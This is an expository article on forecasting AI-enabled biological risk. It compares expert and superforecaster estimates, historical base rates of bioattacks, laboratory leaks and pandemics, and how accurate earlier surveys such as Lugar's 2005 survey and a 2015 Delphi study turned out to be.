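# Forecasting AI-enabled biological risk: base rates, expert estimates and their use in setting priorities

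## What a forecast of biological risk says and how it is made

Biological risk, or biorisk, is the risk that an infectious agent or a toxin harms people, animals or the environment. The harm may begin in nature, as when a virus passes from animals to humans, or with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Much of the recent discussion is about artificial intelligence. AI systems answer detailed questions about biology and propose new biological molecules, and several AI companies test whether their models could help an attacker. These tests measure what a model can do, but not how much more likely a catastrophe becomes as a result. People estimate that with forecasts, which AI developers, charitable funders and career advisers rely on.

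A forecast of biological risk is a probability assigned to an event defined clearly enough that others can later tell whether it happened. The definition specifies the kind of event, how much harm it must cause to count, the period in which it must occur, and its cause. Two forecasts that differ in any of these are forecasts of different events.

### Four exercises and their events

Most of the commonly cited estimates come from a few exercises. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic, meaning an outbreak that people start, by accident or on purpose. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people a very similar question in connection with a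 laboratory trial. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled attacks by lone individuals. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced an older set of estimates. Its 169 participants debated threats to humanity and revised their forecasts as they went, and Williams reported the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Many participants in these exercises were superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

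| Exercise | Event and threshold | Period | Cause | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 2025 survey | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | People | 0.3% (experts) |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | The year 2028 | People, by accident or on purpose | 0.3% (all respondents) |
| Righetti | Epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years | Any one year | One to five attackers without direction from a state or terrorist organisation | 0.15% (author's estimate) |
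| Williams, 2022 tournament | More than 1% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Genetically engineered pathogen | 4% (superforecasters), 10.25% (biorisk experts) |
| Same tournament | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Genetically engineered pathogen | 0.8% and 3% |
| Same tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | Genetically engineered pathogen | 0.01% and 1% |

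A threshold of one per cent of humanity is about 80 million deaths, some 800 times the 100,000 in the first row. Each threshold is also only a minimum, so the 2025 survey counts an epidemic that kills 100,001 people the same as one that kills 50 million. Its 0.3% figure therefore does not measure how severe the epidemic would be.

The kind of event matters as much as its size. Righetti's definition requires a pathogen that spreads from person to person, so his 0.15% figure doesn't cover attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

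The tournament's questions about the deaths of 1% and 10% of humanity each specify a window and a deadline. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reproduces the wording of the 1% question, in which the deaths have to fall within a five-year window before 2030, 2050 or 2100. The superforecasters' median probability for an engineered pathogen was 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is sixteen times the 2030 figure, so a reader who sees only one of them, without its date, could misjudge the risk by that factor.

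Cause is the hardest part to define and to establish. "Human-caused" and "genetically engineered" overlap only partly, since an unmodified virus that escapes from a laboratory freezer is human-caused but not genetically engineered. People may also never agree on where an outbreak came from. For their question about laboratory leaks, the tournament's organisers planned to ask a panel of experts for the probability that a given outbreak had started in a laboratory. If the panel answered 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

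The parts of a forecast are easy to overlook when two forecasts happen to give similar numbers. Teams in the 2022 tournament used history to estimate how often pathogens kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and most often arrived at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. The experts in the 2025 survey gave 0.3% for 2028. The first figure is for mostly natural plagues that kill tens of millions of people, while the second is for an outbreak that people start and that may be hundreds of times smaller, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

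### Ways of producing a number

The oldest method is to count past cases. A forecaster chooses a reference class, the set of past cases that seem comparable, and works out the base rate, which is how often such cases occurred over a period. Choosing the cases is harder than the arithmetic. Participants in the tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons, or also attempts and suspected uses. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question. For most of the weapons questions, that gave a base rate of zero, which is of little use as a forecast.

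Another method is to ask people, usually specialists, superforecasters or both, and report the median of their answers. In the tournament, participants also saw each other's forecasts and argued over them before settling on a final number. Respondents can take account of things that have never happened before, such as a new technology, but nobody can see exactly how they did so.

The third method splits the event into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose an attack needs four steps to succeed, each with a one in ten chance if the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is one in 10,000. If a new tool raises one of those chances to two in ten, the overall chance doubles. A critic can also point to the exact step she disagrees with. Righetti's model works this way, with six parameters that run from the number of people able to make a virus to the deaths that would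 follow. But errors multiply too, so an analyst who sets each of six parameters twice too high gets a result 64 times too high.

In practice, forecasters use the results of one method as inputs to another. When there are no records to supply the numbers for a model of steps, they count similar events or ask people for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general procedure in which experts give, for each parameter and each level of AI capability, a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Righetti drew on case studies of past attacks, reference classes from other fields, interviews and survey forecasts, and then had six specialists and five superforecasters supply their own values.

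Forecasters can use experiments to revise an existing estimate. A trial that measures how well untrained people do laboratory tasks with and without AI provides evidence about one of the steps, though it does not give the probability of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues asked respondents for the probability of the 2028 outbreak before and after learning the result of such a trial, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

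### Baseline, condition and uplift

Forecasts about AI usually pair a baseline risk with a conditional forecast. The baseline risk is the probability a forecaster gives without assuming any further AI capability. The conditional forecast is the probability she gives assuming that something else happens first. In the 2025 survey, the median expert's baseline was 0.3%, and the conditional forecast was 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

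The baseline is an all-things-considered forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever AI progress the respondent expected by then, weighted by how likely she thought it. It is easily mistaken for the risk in a world without AI. If one person gives a baseline of 0.3% and a forecast of 1.5% if the condition is met, she cannot consistently think the condition more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. (Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, since the two middle values may come from different people.) If she then learns that the condition has been met, she must either adopt the 1.5% figure or explain why she has changed her mind about how the condition affects the risk.

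A conditional forecast is also weaker than a causal claim. If AI matches top virologists by a given date, it has probably advanced in other ways too, and some of the extra risk a respondent forecasts may come from those other advances.

Uplift is the causal effect of an AI system on performance, meaning how much better people do at a task with it than with the other tools they have. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, criticised an early study in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to plan an attack, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The study could show that the chatbots supplied information, but not that they supplied more than a search engine would have. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that getting information is an early step in a long process. Uplift on one task can therefore be large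 while the probability of an epidemic hardly changes, if other steps remain difficult.

This discussion involves two kinds of AI system. A large language model (LLM) is a general system that works with text, such as the model behind a chatbot. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes sequences or structures. The best-known relative of these tools is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that anyone can type a question to a chatbot, whereas a user of a design tool has to know what to put in and how to read the output. People therefore usually worry that LLMs spread existing skills to more people and that design tools extend what the most skilled can do.

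The distinction between chatbots and biological tools is becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) includes components of increasingly automated workflows among biological tools, and a researcher whom Transformer interviewed expected AI agents to run specialised tools for a user and explain the results in plain language. A forecast conditional on what a chatbot can do by itself may therefore omit some of what a user could do with a chatbot that operates other software.

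Who the user is matters at least as much. Righetti's range of actors starts with the novice, someone without training in the laboratory work in question, perhaps with a few companions and a basic set-up at home. Next come individuals with relevant doctorates, then organised groups, and finally world-class teams with state backing and budgets that may run to billions of dollars. He chose to study lone individuals partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. He regards his result as something like a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, since it leaves out states and larger groups.

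### One year and many years

Some of the forecasts in the table cover a single year and others most of a century. To compare them one has to convert. If the probability of an event is *p* in every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the probability that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that a year passes without an event. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* years pass without one, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

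| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 3% | about 14% |
| 1.5% | about 14% | about 53% |

The risk over ten years at the higher rate is thus about the same as over fifty years at the lower rate. The tournament teams made the same conversion, noting that a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year would imply a probability of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100.

The weak point is the assumption that *p* stays constant from year to year. The superforecasters' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply annual rates of roughly 0.03% up to 2030, 0.06% from then to 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. When a technology changes quickly, a fifty-year figure calculated from one year's forecast illustrates the scale of the risk but should not be read as a prediction.

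Increases need similar care. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold in relative terms and 1.2 percentage points in absolute terms. Even at the higher rate, 985 years in 1,000 would pass without the event. The relative and absolute figures are both correct, and a writer can alarm or reassure readers by choosing one. The absolute figure is usually more useful for a decision because it can be combined with the harm. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. If the event caused exactly 100,000 deaths, the minimum to count in the survey, the rise would take expected deaths from 300 a year to 1,500. Real epidemics above that threshold could kill far more people, which would make the expected toll higher.

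### Spread, and the trouble with keeping score

The median is the answer with half the responses above it and half below. A few extreme answers have little effect on it, but it doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Parry and colleagues report a median of 0.3%, with a quarter of respondents giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more. At current rates, the lowest quarter expects such an outbreak at most once in 20,000 years, while the highest quarter expects one at least once a century. The same fivefold increase would raise an estimate of 0.005% to 0.025% and an estimate of 1% to 5%.

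The median can also be well below the mean. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is almost 2.3%, nearly all of it due to one person. Reporting the median largely discounts that person's estimate without explaining why it should be discounted. Disagreement between forecasters should also be distinguished from one forecaster's uncertainty about her own estimate. Righetti's estimate of 0.15%, for example, has a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, which describes uncertainty within one model.

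Experience soon shows whether a weather forecaster's probabilities are accurate, but evidence about rare events accumulates far too slowly to settle disputes between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The first forecaster would have given that outcome a probability of 97%, and the second 86%. An observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the first by only 53 to 47. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence than the quiet decade, favouring the higher figure by about five to one.

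Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, as saying that checking predictions of rare events such as bioterrorism against the past is of little help. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that the numbers may be too high or too low.

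The partial remedy is to test the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The tournament's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and in some cases also rewarded participants for predicting what their peers would say. Parry and colleagues scored their respondents on twelve questions with known outcomes, connected with the laboratory trial. Such tests distinguish good forecasters from bad ones on the nearer questions, but it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to later ones. Williams notes that the superforecasters earned their records largely on short-run questions. Even the fifteen most accurate respondents in the exercise by Parry and colleagues disagreed widely about the 2028 outbreak. Their median forecast was somewhat lower than the full group's, at 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a ratio of more than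 seventy to one.

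## The historical record: attacks, laboratory accidents and pandemics

Estimating a base rate requires a list of past cases. The lists of deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents are short, incomplete and made up mostly of small events, and only natural pandemics have killed people on the scale being forecast.

### Deliberate attacks

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), written for the US National Defense University, catalogues the deliberate cases of the twentieth century. Carus searched open sources for every report of terrorists, criminals or covert state operatives using, acquiring, threatening to use or taking an interest in biological agents. The revision that runs to the end of 2000 covers 269 alleged cases, of which he could confirm 180. Of the confirmed cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes. In 33 cases the perpetrators obtained a biological agent, and in 21 of those they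 also used it or tried to.

Criminals account for 16 of the 21 cases and terrorist groups for the other five. Carus could verify harm to people in only one of the terrorist cases. In that case, in 1984, the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in rural Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep local people from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and around 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

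Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to kill on a mass scale. Its resources were comparable to those of some governments, and some of its members had training in microbiology. The sect tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Carus found no evidence that it ever produced any pathogen or toxin. He still counts it as one of his five terrorist users, so that category includes a group that may never have had a biological agent.

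The best-known attack since then came in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American news outlets and two senators. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the toll at 22 infections and five deaths. Anthrax does not spread from person to person. A forecast threshold of 100,000 deaths is 20,000 times the number killed in this attack.

States have carried out far deadlier attacks. During the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 used anthrax, cholera and plague in China, killing thousands of people and possibly many more. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* places the most significant use of biological weapons between 1900 and 1945. Later programmes were large (the Soviet one employed tens of thousands of scientists), but no known attack of comparable size followed. A forecaster who counts only the past fifty years therefore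 leaves out the period in which states used these weapons most.

Trends in the catalogue are hard to interpret. Of the 180 confirmed cases, 153 date from the 1990s, and Carus saw growing interest in biological agents among terrorists and criminals. But he could not classify the perpetrator in 94 of the 153, and nearly all such cases were anthrax hoaxes. His totals also depended on how long he had been searching. Early on, he knew of 12 terrorist cases, three of them from the 1990s. By the 2001 revision he had 27, including 19 from the 1990s.

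### Accidents

Laboratory accidents are more common than attacks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths, or roughly one fatal leak every four years. The true number is probably higher, since nobody tracks such accidents consistently.

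Most of the death tolls are small. In 1978 a leak from a British laboratory caused the last known death from smallpox, a year after the disease had disappeared in nature. In 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air. Officials reported 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The security service reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the real figure is unknown. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the accident until 1992, so a base rate calculated in 1985 could easily have left it out.

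An epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995 and killed about 300. The virus was identical to a strain that laboratories in the region were using, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from one. If they are right, the outbreak was a large human-caused epidemic by number of infections, but it falls far short of a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

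The influenza epidemic of 1977 is the only case in the accepted record that might reach that threshold. It appeared in northeast China in May and spread through the Soviet Union and then worldwide. It mostly infected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before and had some immunity. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one had hardly changed since about 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of its surface proteins with the same protein in the older strains and found four differences among 566 amino acids. The most likely explanation is that someone had kept the virus in a freezer during the intervening decades.

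How the virus got out is less certain. The World Health Organization excluded a laboratory accident at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept such a virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is a more likely source than a single laboratory accident. The virus appeared almost simultaneously in three places in China, and the Soviet Union and China were both testing live influenza vaccines in those years. Many samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of a virus weakened for a live vaccine. Rozo and Gronvall also cite a Chinese virologist's private remark that trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. They consider a deliberate release unlikely but do not rule it out.

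The distinction between a laboratory leak and a failed vaccine trial matters a great deal to Rozo and Gronvall, because opponents of risky virus research were citing the 1977 influenza epidemic as an example of a leak. It matters much less for a forecast of human-caused epidemics, since both are human causes.

The death toll is a bigger problem, because the 1977 epidemic may have passed the threshold of 100,000 deaths, but nobody can be sure that it did. Rozo and Gronvall give a mortality rate below 5 per 100,000 people, slightly less than ordinary seasonal influenza. Applied to the whole world population of about 4.2 billion, that rate gives at most about 210,000 deaths. Published estimates vary widely and run as high as 700,000. A forecast that counts only excess deaths, as Righetti's does, would also have to subtract the influenza deaths expected that season anyway.

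### How often natural pandemics occur

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses records going back to 1600 to estimate how often severe epidemics occur. It measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year, equivalent to about 46 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion.

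They estimated *P*(*i*), the probability that an epidemic stays at or below intensity *i*, from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. If *n* epidemics occur in a year, the probability that all of them stay at or below *i* is *P*(*i*)^*n*. They averaged this probability over the years of a twenty-year period and subtracted the result from 1 to get the annual probability of at least one epidemic more intense than *i*. The method therefore allows the number of epidemics to differ between periods but keeps the distribution of their intensity fixed.

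If epidemics continue at the rate recorded from 2000 to 2019, one as intense as the 1918 epidemic should occur about once in 400 years, a 0.25% chance each year. This is close to the 0.3% to 0.35% that teams in the 2022 tournament most often derived for plagues that kill more than 1% of humanity. At the same rate, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, a 1.7% chance each year. That figure is not obviously too high, because the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed one to four million people.

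Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and they used intensities only from the years before 1946. Their curve therefore describes how deadly epidemics are without modern medicine. Public health measures also reduced deaths from COVID-19. If it would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, as modeling for some countries suggests, an epidemic of that intensity would occur once in 209 years on their curve.

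Marani and colleagues estimate a 1.7% annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 2.5 million people a year. Nearly all such epidemics have been natural. This estimate is more than five times the 0.3% that experts in the 2025 survey gave for a human-caused epidemic, even though the survey used a far lower threshold.

### Fifty years without an event

No known deliberate attack in the past fifty years has caused an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Statisticians have several ways to infer more from such a record than a base rate of zero.

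One is to find the annual probability *p* above which fifty years without an event would have had less than a 5% chance. For *n* years, this 95% upper limit is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. For fifty years that is 3/50, or 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation).

To get a best guess rather than an upper limit, a forecaster has to start from a prior, an assumption about which values of *p* were plausible before she looked at the record. Laplace's rule assumes that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *k* events in *n* years, its estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which for no events in fifty years is 1/52, or about 2%. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1. Its estimate is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which for the same record is about 1%.

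These answers differ by a factor of two only because they use different priors. Neither formula uses any facts about biology. Laplace's rule would also give 2% a year for an asteroid strike that kills 100,000 people, because that has not happened in fifty years either. Experts who answer 0.3% are using information that the formulas leave out, such as the very large gap between the death toll of the deadliest recent attack and the threshold.

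The estimates also depend on the period chosen. If the count starts in 1945, the upper limit falls to just under 4%, Laplace's estimate to 1.2% and the Jeffreys estimate to 0.6%. These lower figures are reliable only if the 1950s are a fair guide to the 2020s.

### Counting 1977 and COVID-19

Many of the forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks, so the reference class has to include both. The count then depends on two disputed cases, the 1977 influenza and COVID-19. A fifty-year window ending in 2026 begins in 1977, so it only just includes the influenza. COVID-19 has about seven million recorded deaths, and Dhawan and colleagues describe its origin as uncertain.

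| Events counted in 50 years | 95% lower limit | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deliberate epidemics only) | 0 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| One (1977 influenza) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Two (1977 influenza and COVID-19) | 0.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 12.1% |

A forecaster who is unsure about the origin of COVID-19 can count it as a fraction of an event instead of choosing between the last two rows, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament planned to do for disputed outbreaks. If she thinks a laboratory origin is 30% likely and also counts 1977, she has 1.3 events, and Laplace's rule gives 2.3/52, or 4.4% a year. Certainty of a natural origin gives 3.8% and certainty of a laboratory origin gives 5.8%, so the dispute changes the estimated frequency by a factor of about 1.5.

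The estimated harm from laboratory accidents depends heavily on whether COVID-19 is included. Spread over fifty years, the 210,000 deaths from the 1977 influenza come to about 4,000 a year. The seven million deaths from COVID-19 come to 140,000 a year, so even a 30% chance of a laboratory origin adds 42,000 expected deaths a year. Neither case helps much in forecasting attacks, because the count of deliberate epidemics would still be zero even if COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident.

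Nearly all the later estimates fit within the first row. An annual risk of 0.3% implies an 86% chance of fifty years without an event, and a risk of 1.5%, the survey's conditional forecast, implies a 47% chance. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% for attacks by lone individuals fits easily, as does its whole 90% range. The record can rule out a 10% annual risk of deliberate epidemics, but it is too short to distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

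The second row is harder to reconcile with the lowest estimates. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in fifty years is 0.25%. If the 1977 influenza killed more than 100,000 people, these respondents need a reason to think that the risk has fallen a long way since. One possible reason is that influenza laboratories in 1977 worked without modern safety rules and protective equipment, as Rozo and Gronvall point out.

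The third row would put the lower limit at 0.7%, above the experts' median of 0.3%. Anyone who is confident that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and also counts the 1977 influenza pandemic as a laboratory-related event should either give a higher estimate than most experts or explain what has lowered the risk since.

### Changing technology and extreme events

All these calculations assume a constant annual probability, but critics object that technology has changed it. Constant rates are a poor assumption even for natural epidemics. Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over their record. They estimate that an epidemic like that of 1918 was a once-in-91-years event when it happened and is a once-in-400-years event today. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible over the coming decades, the interval would fall to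 127 years.

Counting only recent years makes the record more relevant but leaves very little data. There has been no such epidemic in the four years or so since chatbots came into wide use, and applying Laplace's rule to that record gives a probability of 1/6, or 17% a year, which is not a believable forecast. A longer period contains more evidence but is less relevant.

Forecasters do better to use the record as a starting point and adjust it openly. If a forecaster believes that the risk was 0.3% a year and that new technology has multiplied it by five, she can say so, and others can dispute the multiplier. A few years without an event would be only weak evidence against her estimate of 1.5% a year.

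It is also debatable whether the risk has risen or fallen. Biotechnology has become cheaper and more people know how to use it, but vaccines and laboratory safety have also improved. More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, and Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Even so, no biological attack in the country since 2001 has been deadlier than that year's anthrax letters.

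The objection is strongest for the most extreme outcomes. 80,000 Hours relays an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that the natural risk of human extinction must be very low, because humanity has survived for some 200,000 years. Over 2,000 centuries, the formula for zero events gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15% per century. This limit is less secure than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. The argument works for natural hazards because they were present throughout that time. Humanity's long survival is no evidence that engineered pathogens, which are recent, are safe.

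The other common objection to counting events is that a few extreme ones cause most of the harm. The data on natural epidemics support this. Marani and colleagues found that, in the severe range, the probability of exceeding a given intensity (the rate at which an epidemic kills people) falls in proportion to the intensity raised to the power of −0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in severity contributes roughly twice as much expected harm as the step below it. The average harm over a short record will usually be too low, because the worst events have probably not happened yet.

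This objection applies to estimates of expected deaths, but not to forecasts of whether an epidemic will pass a threshold. To estimate expected deaths, a forecaster also needs a view about how bad the worst outcomes could be, and the historical record is of limited help. Estimates of the death toll of the 1918 pandemic alone range from 20 million to 100 million. Modern medicine may make the worst natural outcomes less likely than the old data suggest. A pathogen designed to do harm could be worse than anything in the data, and there is no past case from which to estimate how much worse.

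### Why attacks have been rare

Part of the explanation is that few people want to kill at random on a large scale. Even most of those who turned to biological agents had smaller aims. Carus's cases include 16 attempts at extortion and 21 that aimed at murder, often by people who hoped the death would look natural. A group called Dark Harvest dumped soil from an island where Britain had tested an anthrax bomb, to protest that the island was still contaminated. The soil was in a form very unlikely to hurt anyone. Carus identified at least two terrorist groups that clearly wanted to cause mass death, Aum Shinrikyo and a small American group called R.I.S.E.

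Attackers who did want to cause mass death lacked the ability. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff but failed to produce a working biological weapon. Its nerve gas attack killed far fewer people than it might have, which Manheim attributes to poor planning of the release. Few people have either the skill or the motive for such an attack, and hardly any have both.

AI most directly affects skill. Righetti identifies three technical barriers that AI could lower: finding a virus capable of causing an epidemic, learning the laboratory work, and planning an attack without getting caught. If skill and motive are independent, ten times as many capable people would mean ten times as many who are both capable and willing, even if nobody's intentions changed. AI's effect on motive is less obvious, although some people who now dismiss an attack as hopeless might consider one that seemed feasible.

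How much AI would raise the risk by supplying skill depends on whether a lack of skill or a lack of motive has kept attacks rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. The many trained biologists who never attack anyone are good evidence that motive is rare among people with the skill, but much weaker evidence about what someone with the motive would do if an AI system supplied the skill. Biosecurity experts still disagree on that question.

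## Expert surveys from 2005 to 2022

Forecasters usually turn to experts when there are no past cases to count. Some older surveys covered only the next five or ten years, so anyone can now compare the answers with what happened.

### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is an early and widely cited survey by Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. He collected answers from 85 of the 132 specialists he approached, among them former defense secretaries, diplomats and weapons inspectors. He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The biological question was about a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", but he did not define either term numerically.

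| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Estimates of biological risk ranged across almost the whole scale. Three respondents put the ten-year risk below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more.

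Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of an attack of any of these kinds was as high as 50% over five years and as much as 70% over ten, though he had not asked anyone to estimate the combined risk. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They say that no combination of the medians or averages produces those two figures. If the four risks are independent, however, the medians imply similar figures, a 48% chance of at least one attack within five years and a 67% chance within ten.

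Lugar warned against multiplying the figures in this way, because the risks are not independent. If the conditions that make one kind of attack likely also favour the others, the combined risk is lower, so his 50% makes more sense as a ceiling. Much of that 50% came from dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material. Without them, the same calculation gives 31% over five years.

### Checking the answers against events

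Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the questions had happened by 2024. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly, which is only partly fair because one of their comparisons counts only the respondents who answered zero as correct. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance also expects it not to happen nine times out of ten. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake four years after the survey, joking that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

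A fairer test is how likely the experts thought the actual outcome was. The median respondent put the chance of ten years without a biological attack at 80%. For all four kinds of attack together, again assuming independence, the ten-year medians imply a 33% chance of no attack and the averages imply 20%, neither of which is low enough to discredit the panel.

An illustration by Booker and colleagues supports this milder verdict. They started with the answers about a nuclear attack and updated them on the absence of attacks, which lowered the five-year average only from 16.4% to 12.8%. The absence of attacks is strong evidence only against the highest answers, such as 97%, which left at most a 3% chance of no attack.

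Some of the high answers may not have been real estimates. On the five-year biological question, 8.4% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 3.6% in the band below and 1.2% in the band above. Booker and colleagues infer that many respondents wrote exactly 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, which may partly explain why the average for a biological attack was almost twice the median.

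Senator Lugar meant his survey to start a discussion and cautioned that it was not a scientific poll, but it became a standard source for the probability of an attack. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite it, and classed only 14 of them as critical of its methods or results. Of the 94 documents that quote its figures, only 14 mention how much the answers varied.

A commission set up by the US Congress made a bolder forecast in December 2008. As *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* recounts, the commissioners thought it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The forecast set no minimum number of deaths, so a small chemical attack might have counted, but no attack on the scale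 Lugar asked about followed.

### The 2015 Delphi survey

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Their 59 participants, who included past and present US officials, academics and people from industry, estimated the chance that a biological weapons attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The estimates ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Risk* (2015).

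The threshold was low enough that the Rajneeshees' salmonella attack of 1984, which killed nobody, would have met it easily. If that was the only such attack in the fifty years before the survey, the Jeffreys and Laplace estimates are 2.9% and 3.8% a year, or about 25% and 32% over ten years. The participants' average was roughly twice the ten-year estimates, so they must have expected the next decade to be considerably more dangerous than the previous five.

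The decade ended in 2025 without a publicly known attack of that size. The average forecast implied a 42.5% chance of this outcome, so it is mild evidence that the group's estimates were too high overall. It is much stronger evidence against the individual forecasts near 100%.

Even after reading each other's answers, participants gave estimates that spanned the entire scale. Their backgrounds explain some of the disagreement. Participants trained in biology gave lower estimates than the others, and baby boomers tended to give higher estimates than younger people.

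### Estimates of extinction before the tournament

In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk answered an informal survey about disasters before 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report median estimates of 2% for human extinction from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. They call the estimates highly subjective and probably unreliable, because the organisers did not adjust for who chose to respond or give respondents practice in estimating probabilities.

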